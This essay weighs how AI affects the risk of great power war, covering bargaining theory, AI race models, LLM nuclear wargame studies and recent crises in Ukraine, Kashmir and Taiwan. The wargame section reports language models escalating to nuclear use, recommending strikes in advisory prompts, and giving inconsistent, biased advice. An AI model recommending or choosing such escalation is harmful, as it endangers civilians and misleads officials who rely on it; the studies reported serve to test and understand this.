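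The general forecast already accounts for AI. Metaculus users list the approach of AGI as a reason to expect World War III, alongside rising military budgets and China's support for Russia's defence industry. The slight rise in the implied annual risk since 2022 could be due to AI, the war in Ukraine or something else. AI might change the causes of war so much that the historical record stops being useful, but that is an argument about mechanisms, and forecasters have not yet reliably estimated how much AI contributes to the risk of great power war.

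### The case without AI

Past wars support a strong case for prevention on ordinary humanitarian grounds, whatever one thinks about AI. Clare put the chance of World War III by 2050 at 10%. If it killed as many people as World War II did, that would be 6.6 million expected deaths, or about 240,000 a year. This is about a quarter of the annual toll of lead poisoning, which is much easier to reduce, but a war with modern weapons could easily be several times worse than World War II.

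The longtermist case is shakier. Clare's estimates for an extinction-level war range from one in 4,000 to 1%, and removing AI's share lowers the bottom of that range to one in 5,000. Grilo would put the figure billions of times lower. A longtermist who thinks AI has a several per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe will rank it well above war, even at Clare's highest estimate. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today has much less reason to wait for the dispute about heavy tails to end.

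For that person, even modest improvements are valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that better crisis communication cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by a tenth. That would prevent at least 50,000 deaths in expectation by 2045 using the experts' 5% estimate, or at least 10,000 using the superforecasters' 1%.

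## How AI could cause or prevent a great power war

The belief that AI substantially raises the risk of a great power war rests mainly on theory. Researchers usually start from the bargaining theory of war, which is much older than the AI race.

### Why states fight when both would gain by settling

War destroys things that both sides value. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, the stronger one would win a war 80% of the time, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 from fighting. War is then worth 70 to the stronger state (80 − 10) and 10 to the weaker one (20 − 10). Any peaceful split that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three possible reasons why rational leaders don't always find such a split. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies them to AI.

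Private information can keep rivals from reaching a peaceful settlement. Each government knows more than its rival about its own forces and resolve, and has reason to exaggerate both. The Soviet Union is said to have flown the same planes over a parade twice to make its air force look larger. If both sides expect to win a war, no compromise will satisfy them both. AI probably makes this problem worse, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what is running inside it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that a government might enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy has already broken into its systems.

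Some stakes, such as a holy site, are hard to divide. Fearon thought this rarely explained a war by itself, because states can offer something else in exchange or even draw lots. Taiwan may be nearly indivisible for leaders who see it as a matter of territorial integrity. Only one state can have a decisive lead in AI, but states could share much of the wealth it produced.

The third reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them can't credibly promise to keep it after growing stronger. Another political scientist, Robert Powell, showed that a large shift in power can lead to war even when each side knows everything about the other. Most of the worry about AI concerns this problem.

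### A worked example

In a two-period model, a declining state and a rising state divide a prize worth 1 in each period. If they fight in the first period, the winner keeps both prizes. The declining state would win a war with probability p1 in the first period and p2 in the second, and fighting would reduce its payoff by c.

Attacking now is worth 2·p1 − c to the declining state. If it waits, its rival can offer at most the whole first prize today, worth 1. In the second period, the rival will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting, which is p2 − c. The rival can promise more, but nothing will make it keep the promise. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + p2 − c. The cost c cancels out, so the declining state attacks if 2·p1 − p2 is greater than 1.

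This rule holds if p2 is at least c. If p2 is smaller, the declining state cannot credibly threaten to fight later, so it gets nothing in the second period and attacks only if 2·p1 − c is greater than 1.

| Case | p1 | p2 | c | Attacking is worth | Waiting is worth at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep decline | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | War |
| Gentle decline | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Peace |
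| Steep decline, certain nuclear retaliation | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Peace |
| Steep decline, one-in-five chance of nuclear retaliation | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | War |

With c = 1, attacking is worth 2·p1 − 1, which can't exceed 1 even if victory is certain. Nuclear weapons prevent war by making it too destructive to be worth starting, even though they don't make the rising state's promises any more believable.

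AI could bring the problem back if a government expected it to remove the rival's ability to retaliate, because c would then fall towards its old value. This exception fits a state that already has the better AI and expects others to catch up. A state that is behind might instead fear losing its own deterrent, and with it far more than the second prize. Suppose that this loss would also subtract 1 from the value of its outcome, and that only a successful attack could prevent it. Waiting is then worth 1 − 1 = 0, and attacking is worth 2·p1 − 1 − (1 − p1), so even this state gains from attacking only if p1, the chance of success, is above two-thirds.

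The last row of the table matters because leaders may persuade themselves that a limited strike won't provoke nuclear retaliation. The example also assumes that governments are calm and act for the whole country. The economist Chris Blattman's list of the causes of war, which 80,000 Hours uses, includes leaders who gain personally from war, motives such as revenge or glory, and misjudgement.

### Would an AI lead justify an attack?

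In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, asked whether states might go to war over AGI. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, covers three scenarios. It puts the probability of war low in absolute terms, but finds that a state is relatively more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A possible reason, given in the worked example, is that the holder of a monopoly may be the only state that can hope to escape retaliation.

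A preventive war makes sense to the state that is behind only if that state sees its rival's lead coming, expects the lead to grow quickly, believes it will be decisive, and thinks force can stop it.

Views differ on whether rivals would recognize advanced AI as a threat. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would fight a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, particularly if they regard superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction. One reader told Delaney that advanced AI would mostly look like a commercial product, and that its military uses would spread gradually, as computers did. But *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a project to build superintelligence would be too large to hide. Rivals may also see a government behind a company's work. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing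 program, as a sign of American state power, according to research quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026).

Leaders' beliefs could therefore matter more than the technology. The newsletter Import AI concluded from the RAND paper that briefing politicians on how powerful AI may become could make a preventive attack more likely. But leaving them uninformed is hardly safer if they then find out during a crisis. Donald Trump has already declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", so it may be too late to keep leaders uninformed anyway.

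If AI improves a country's forces bit by bit, rivals can keep up, and the decline looks like the second row of the table. Katzke and Futerman accept that only a very rapid or sudden leap would give a country a decisive military advantage. Software may well improve that quickly, but factories, supply chains and armies probably won't. For this reason, Karl Mueller of RAND assumes that AGI will need more than a few years to spread through major economies and militaries, in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

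Delaney thinks a country that alone built superintelligence would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage. Another of his readers, after looking into the question, put the chance below 10%. Fearon, writing thirty years after his article on bargaining, sides with the sceptics in the same collection. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right with no chance to rehearse them. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its control systems from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. An attempt to build a perfect missile defence would fail for similar reasons.

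Fearon's argument is persuasive about what a sensible attacker would try, but less reassuring about how a frightened defender would react. A government can't test whether its submarines are still hidden from a rival's AI, and the precautions it takes, such as dispersing more weapons or shortening launch procedures, carry their own risks. Fearon expects expensive and dangerous arms racing if AI weakens existing deterrents.

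**Stoppable.** An attacker could target data centres, chip factories, power lines or researchers, using missiles, hackers, saboteurs or assassins. Mueller points out that defending all these targets is expensive. But damaging a programme is easier than ending it, and Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. China might also prefer to let American companies do the hard work, then steal the results and apply them better, which it couldn't do if it attacked first. But Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival would only have to destroy enough to erase the lead, and might expect a cyber or conventional strike to stay limited. Some strategists hope that threats of such sabotage will keep the peace.

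All four conditions have to hold at once, so there is good reason to accept RAND's finding that a deliberate war over AGI is unlikely. The risk would rise sharply if a government became convinced that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues compare that situation to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to avoid what it saw as a worse danger.

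AI could also contribute to a war that isn't mainly about AI. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race gives the US and China another reason to care who controls the island. Such a war wouldn't require a sudden leap in AI or a plan to disarm a rival, and it seems at least as plausible as an attack on a data centre.

### What AI changes about a shift in power

Commitment problems and preventive attacks both arise without AI. 80,000 Hours considers a commitment problem central to relations between the United States and China because China's economy has been growing faster, so a deal that looks fair today may look unbalanced in twenty years. States have also bombed, sabotaged or considered attacking one another's nuclear programmes.

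One difference between AI and economic growth is how quickly they could change the balance of power. Growth takes decades, and governments can adjust their agreements along the way. An AI that helped build better AI might change the balance while a single agreement is still in force.

A larger difference is that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. Economic growth alone no longer lets a strong state conquer a weak one that has nuclear weapons. As Fearon notes, North Korea's economy is minuscule next to those of China, South Korea or the United States, yet none of them could safely invade it. The most alarming versions of the argument depend on AI changing this. Fearon thinks it won't, and if he is right, an AI lead is one more source of wealth and battlefield advantage.

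AI also makes it harder for the leading state to reassure others. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A costly gesture today might mean little to a country that AI later made vastly richer. The officials who made a promise might leave office, or change their minds once they had overwhelming power. Public promises work partly because voters punish leaders who break them, but Americans might not punish a president for breaking one made to a foreign rival.

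Patell and Guest still think reassurance could help. A rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether the United States would use it against them. A government with all these doubts may need only a little reassurance to decide against war.

### Faster and more automated war

AI could also make a war more likely, or harder to stop, by speeding up the fighting. Rendall and colleagues worry that competition will push armies to automate, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear power that was losing ground might hand some launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. An AI might miss things that people grasp intuitively, or an enemy might trick it.

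Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident. If so, automation matters more after a confrontation has begun. Two governments that would have backed down if they'd had a night to reconsider may not have that time if their drones and cyber weapons are exchanging fire within minutes. This is a commitment and information problem, because neither side can be sure that the other's machines will stop when its leaders order them to.

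The more dramatic fear, that an AI will launch nuclear missiles by itself, is widespread. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cited AI in nuclear decision-making when it set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight in 2026. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* rejects the idea that an AI could launch missiles by itself any time soon.

Some military uses of AI may favour peace. According to War on the Rocks, automated retaliation could deter an attack, but it could also launch by accident. Fearon suggests that if generals all suspect their armies' computers have been hacked, none can be confident that a complicated offensive will work. He also guesses that better surveillance and targeting will help defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. AI might also help forces hide. A RAND study, summarised in MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial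 Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), advises the American military to use AI for deception, among other things. If these guesses are right, p1 falls for everyone and fewer attacks look worthwhile.

### How rivalry could make AI less safe

International tension can also affect AI. In the standard model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

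A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams cut safety until none of them could do better by changing only its own safety level. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, they settle on s = μ ÷ (e·n), or on complete safety if that is 1 or more. If everyone knows every team's skill, the winner's safety level is its skill lead over the second team divided by e. A team that is ahead by 0.3 in a race with full enmity (e = 1) therefore takes a 70% risk of disaster.

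The table applies the model's formulas with μ = 1, which means that skill and risk-taking matter about equally.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, because they depend on the choice of μ and the model assumes a single winner, identical levels of enmity, and no way to slow down, share technology or start a war. But the direction of each effect is informative. Less enmity always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. Information about capabilities also tends to raise it, because a team that knows the race is close has a strong reason to cut corners.

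In bargaining theory, states are less likely to fight if they know each other's strength, but in the race model, the same knowledge can make them more reckless. Proof that a rival is keeping to a safety agreement should help in both cases, so inspections to check compliance seem more promising than announcements about capability.

Later models changed some of the assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams choose repeatedly instead of once. Safe development is slower and costs more at each step. Only the team that takes a risk is exposed to it, though the results are the same if the harm spreads to others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) extends this model to networks in which some competitors have more connections than others. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) returns to the original race and adds a promise to share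 the winnings, which should have much the same effect as lower enmity.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, players release AGI even though they expect to lose by doing so, because going first is still better than following. Voluntary pauses achieve little in this model because they don't change the payoffs.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind led people to take risks, and their general appetite for risk could not explain the results alone. Participants weren't making decisions for a country, but the finding fits the formal models and doesn't depend on players being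 perfectly rational.

The competitors need not be states. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the 2025 collection, says that competition between AI companies already leads them to cut corners. Better relations between Washington and Beijing would leave that commercial race in place, so they might improve AI safety less than one would expect from the model's enmity figures. They would mainly remove the argument that any regulation hands victory to a foreign rival.

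### How AI could make war less likely

AI might help governments check whether others are keeping their agreements, including agreements about nuclear weapons. Brundage also thinks governments could verify limits on the most advanced AI. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, and few companies make the best chips, so inspectors could add up the computing power a country used for each purpose and look for a large amount that nobody could explain.

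Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, are less hopeful because civilian and military AI look so alike that thorough inspections would expose economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead form a cartel that marks military systems so that others can recognise them. Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, believe that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI. That might be true of a secret government programme, but it is less plausible if companies develop superintelligence in the same data centres they use to serve customers. Better algorithms could also eventually let such a project run on less hardware, which would leave inspectors less to find.

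Better intelligence could remove some of the private information that causes wars. Sarah Kreps argues that the uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, and that AGI might later improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. A quick and open race would shorten that period. But the race models are a reason to fear the speed she recommends, and competitors have little incentive to be open. Accurate intelligence can also give a government more reason to attack, if it learns that it is about to fall permanently behind.

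AI advice might help a president who receives warning of a nuclear attack and may have only minutes and few advisers. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* suggests that a well-designed system could help the president compare the military effects and civilian deaths of different responses. The system wouldn't have to be perfect to improve on a tired person reading a briefing book, but it would need safeguards against deception and against leaders who trust it too much.

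Delaney is interested in AI that detects lies, which could let leaders show during negotiations that they mean what they sign. This would help establish a current leader's intentions but not a successor's. An AI that refused to help its own government overpower other countries would address the commitment problem more directly, provided that foreign governments could inspect it and nobody could secretly retrain it.

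The fear of losing control of AI may be the most important reason for rivals to cooperate, and it has no close equivalent in an ordinary shift of power. Whether this fear is enough depends partly on the incentives each side faces. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the race as a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that model in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that racing makes accidents more likely and encourages the opponent to race too. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. Inspections could solve a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma, proof that the other side had stopped would only make cheating more tempting unless cheats also faced a penalty.

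Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the AI race could create conditions for cooperation. But governments would have to believe in these dangers and fear them more than they fear each other. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people said "better dead than Red" during the Cold War.

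That slogan amounts to an enmity of 1 or more in the race model. A government that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster gains nothing by slowing down to let the rival finish safely. Warnings about AI therefore work better between states that can tolerate each other's success. Diplomacy that makes Beijing and Washington less afraid of each other could make those warnings more effective, even if it deals only with Taiwan or nuclear weapons.

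## Wargames with people and with language models

There are theoretical reasons why AI might make war more likely, but we can't work out from theory how often a leader, or a machine advising one, would choose to escalate. Researchers have tried to find out with wargames, in which players make decisions in an invented crisis. In the most widely reported recent games, the players were large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The models often used nuclear weapons, which news outlets reported as a warning about real wars, but much of the nuclear use depended on the rules of the games.

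### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional attacks, to nuclear strikes on cities.

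In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached or passed the rung for limited nuclear use. In the remaining game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns, and neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. No model ever chose any of the ladder's eight kinds of concession, some of which were purely symbolic.

Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of all nuclear-level moves, and after only 18% of those at or above the rung for nuclear use. Disbelief doesn't seem to be the main reason, since opponents rated Claude and GPT-5.2 "highly credible" about half the time and "not credible" less than a tenth of the time. But this rating measured whether a player did what it had announced, and GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then held back. In games without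 a deadline, its opponents learned that they could safely exploit its restraint, and it lost every time. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply when it otherwise faced certain defeat, and it won 75% of them.

Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a war, because two copies of Claude that trusted each other's word finished a game in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 trusted each other just as much and never fired a nuclear weapon. Each pairing played only one game, and the scenarios differed, so these results don't show what effect, if any, credibility had.

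### What the rules rewarded

On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action took territory from the other, and a large enough lead won the game. Another rule reduced the value of threatening all-out nuclear war until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one.

The briefings also encouraged escalation. One told players that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In games about a rising and a declining power, models argued for acting before the balance shifted, much as the theory of preventive war predicts. Payne counts this as support for such theories, but Claude was quoting its instructions, which said the opportunity might not come again.

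*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum critique of the study, focuses on another rule, under which random accidents could replace a nuclear-level move with one up to three rungs higher but never with a lower one. Two of the three all-out wars began with such an accident, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a set of tactical strikes in the other. The critique also notes that even the most aggressive model chose nuclear use or a higher rung in at most 11% of its moves. That is far lower than the figure of 95% of games, although one such move is enough to start a nuclear war. Both figures include threats to destroy cities, which are higher on the ladder than a limited strike.

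In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries through a border crisis. The players set their own goals and wrote their moves freely. The analysts expected nuclear escalation, but the players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis became a nuclear war. As they acknowledge, this is only a hint that goals matter, because they ran each version just a few times. A few hundred runs of a single model would be enough for a proper test.

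The rules probably don't fully explain why the models used nuclear weapons. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game for two models, the designers changed the rules to make conventional conquest easier. All 18 earlier matches had ended in nuclear victories, and 28 of the next 36 still did. Conquest took about 12 turns when it worked, compared with 19 for a nuclear win, yet the models seldom managed it. They may have favored nuclear weapons for some other reason, or they may just have been bad at maneuvering conventional forces.

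Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suspect that models escalate because of the texts they learn from. Nuclear strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons when they speak in public, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. This explanation is plausible, but models trained on similar texts have behaved very differently. In the simulations described in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, nuclear use usually stayed limited and most games ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

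### One model, three tests

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI tested language models without an opponent to beat or territory to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crises written by experts and asked each model to recommend one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8–22% of answers depending on the model.

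In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move against a rival without nuclear weapons. According to the prompt, the country's leaders expected to win, a launch would guarantee victory, and nobody could retaliate. The prompt didn't mention civilians. In English, six of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs, even when their side was already far ahead and would have won anyway.

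GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a nuclear-armed state in a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Reached the nuclear-use rung or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country for up to 12–20 turns | Reached it in every game |
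| Touchent, in English | Advise on a strike that can't fail | Launched in every run |

The rows count different things, since a model has many chances to go nuclear in a game but only one in a single answer. Even so, GPT-5.2 went from almost never recommending a nuclear attack to always recommending one. There is no single rate at which it recommends nuclear war, and none of these numbers would predict its advice to a real defence ministry.

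Smaller changes, such as switching the language, also had large effects. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of Touchent's runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When its own side was well ahead, it launched in 40% of runs with the English prompt. Adding an instruction to that prompt to reason in English raised this to 93%, while adding one to reason in Japanese gave 37%. The models that launched almost every time in English did so in Japanese too.

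When Jensen and colleagues asked models each question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of that gap may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

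### Earlier games, and a comparison with people

The 2024 experiments that started this debate used models that are now old. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight countries over 14 days, with the same model running all eight. The countries could choose from 27 actions, including peace talks, arms purchases and nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, even when the game began without a conflict, and none showed a significant fall in escalation by the end. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, and two other models used them in about 0.2% of their actions or less. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, used them in about 7% of its actions, and once explained the choice with "We have it! Let's use it."

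No people played that game, so it can't show whether models are more warlike than humans. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the two directly. In its wargame, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the US president in a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams in the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. That number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

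The models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways and less in others. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let an AI weapon pick targets, but all three models were more likely to hold fire until somebody shot at them. The models were poor at imitating individuals. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did.

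It isn't clear whether newer models are more or less dangerous than these. Payne and Jensen et al. each designed new tests rather than repeating old ones, and results depend too much on the test for meaningful comparisons between them. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of the 2024 simulation, but with only one small model, to find out whether users could restrain it. Telling the model, in fewer than 50 words, to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57% and ended its use of nuclear weapons.

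Instructions can also backfire. In the Taiwan Strait game, the president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid an escalating crisis. Adding these to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels.

### How people respond to military AI

Human behaviour matters more than language models' behaviour for the risk of war in the near future, and there is less evidence about it. The experts in the Taiwan Strait game had a new AI-enabled weapon. Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that it was accurate and others that it wasn't, and also varied how well the crew was trained. Neither had a detectable effect on the teams' decisions, though with only 48 teams the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. The teams did respond differently depending on whether China tried to escalate or to preserve the status quo after the weapon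 misfired and killed Chinese militia members.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a wargame experiment in which the balance of AI capabilities between rivals didn't seem to change how risky experienced national security players thought escalation was. The think tank still saw a danger in how states would fight, because an attack on a rival's military networks might blind the rival and set off an automated system for nuclear retaliation.

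Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, who found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. If so, a government might be tempted to give up some control to win a standoff.

Tabletop exercises about a race to AGI, such as Intelligence Rising, have people play governments and AI companies. In Panda and Reddie's terms, games like these are exploratory. They can reveal a route to war that nobody had considered, or show officials how quickly they might lose control of a race. But they usually have no comparison group playing through the same years without AGI, so even if many sessions ended in conflict, one couldn't tell how much of that conflict was due to AI.

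### Models as advisers

No state is known to let a language model decide whether to go to war. According to Jensen and colleagues, all the nuclear-armed states but Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. A model launching missiles in a game is therefore weak evidence that AI will start a real nuclear war.

Advice from models is a more realistic concern. Armed forces already use AI to analyse intelligence and support decisions, and developers are building tools to help senior officials plan for crises and compare responses. If such a tool regularly included a nuclear threat among its suggested responses, officials might come to see it as an ordinary option. Rivera and colleagues also worry that people will approve a model's proposals with little thought, which would leave humans only nominally in charge.

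The two main faults in the models' answers, inconsistency and bias, call for different remedies. Asking the same question several times would reveal inconsistency, which an official who asked once would miss. But repetition doesn't remove a bias, because every copy of the model has it. As League and Dawson put it, weighing a steak a hundred times doesn't help if the butcher's thumb is on the scale. Detecting a bias requires an outside standard, such as experts' answers to the same questions, and Jensen and colleagues didn't have one.

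These studies also did not test whether people with a model's advice escalate more than people without it. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) draws on a wargame with NATO defence attachés, but it examined whether AI could convincingly play an enemy state. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues for controlled wargames on how AI could affect nuclear decisions. The obvious design would give some teams of officials a model, others the same model with an instruction to look for ways to de-escalate, and the rest only human staff. Until someone runs that experiment, the existing games justify testing AI advisers carefully, but they give little reason to raise one's estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China.

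## What recent wars and crises turned on

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, nuclear-armed states have fought or threatened other countries often enough to test whether the danger of great power war now comes mainly from AI. AI counts here as a cause if the parties would probably not have fought or made threats without it, and as a means of fighting if their forces used it to find or hit targets. In some crises, AI was neither a cause nor a means of fighting.

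### Ukraine and Russia's nuclear threats

Russia's invasion of Ukraine can be explained without reference to AI. Russia invaded to stop Ukraine from being an independent country that chose its own allies. Vladimir Putin had published an essay in 2021 arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and he had objected to NATO's expansion for many years before that.

The risk of nuclear use seems to have peaked in the autumn of 2022, after Ukrainian troops broke through near Kharkiv and began to threaten the Russian army around Kherson. Putin said he would defend Russian territory by all available means, added that he wasn't bluffing, and then annexed four Ukrainian regions. President Biden said the risk of "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban Missile Crisis. Some American officials reportedly thought Russian nuclear use was about as likely as not if the southern front collapsed.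 The front didn't collapse, and in November the Russians withdrew from Kherson in good order.

Both sides held back in the war in Ukraine. NATO countries sent weapons but refused to send troops or enforce a no-fly zone, and Russia did not attack the supply depots in Poland. The United States privately warned Russia of catastrophic consequences if it used nuclear weapons, while China and India, whose trade Russia needed, publicly opposed their use. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows which of these mattered most, or how serious Russia's nuclear threats were.

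In November 2024 Russia loosened its published conditions for using nuclear weapons, and two days later it fired a new type of missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro. It warned the United States about half an hour beforehand through a channel the two countries had set up in the 1980s.

AI did change the fighting. Both armies acquired drones that can stay on a target after jamming cuts the pilot's signal, and American officers used Maven, a targeting system, to help Ukraine find Russian equipment. An army that used such tools to rout a nuclear power could provoke a threat like Putin's. But Ukraine's advances in 2022 owed much more to thin Russian lines, Western rockets and ordinary intelligence than to AI.

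### Kashmir and the Himalayan border

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7 India fired missiles at sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir, and four days of air combat, drone attacks and strikes on air bases followed. Dozens of people died in the conflict. One of the air bases struck was close to the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

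India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir since 1947. AI played at most a minor part in the 2025 fighting, though it helped confuse the public. One AI-generated video appeared to show a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets.

India said it had kept its first strikes away from military sites to limit escalation. American officials telephoned both governments, and the two armies' directors of operations agreed over their own hotline to stop fighting. Trump took credit for the ceasefire, while India said the two armies had arranged it themselves. Pakistan flew Chinese-made fighters, and an Indian general later said that China had given Pakistan live intelligence during the fighting.

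AI mattered even less on the border between India and China. 80,000 Hours lists the deadly skirmishes of 2020–21 among its main examples of rising tension. The worst, in June 2020, killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese. The men fought with clubs and stones, largely because the two countries had agreed in 1996 not to open fire near the line that divides them. Troops clashed again in December 2022, with injuries but no deaths. The governments have since agreed on patrols, but they still disagree about where the border runs.

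A few dozen deaths are far fewer than the 1,000 that would make this a great power war. But both countries have nuclear weapons, and a rule against shooting offers little protection once someone breaks it.

### Taiwan and its chips

Beijing's claim to Taiwan goes back to the end of the Chinese civil war in 1949, decades before the 1987 founding of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The claim led to crises in 1954 and 1958, and during the second, American commanders considered nuclear strikes on Chinese airfields.

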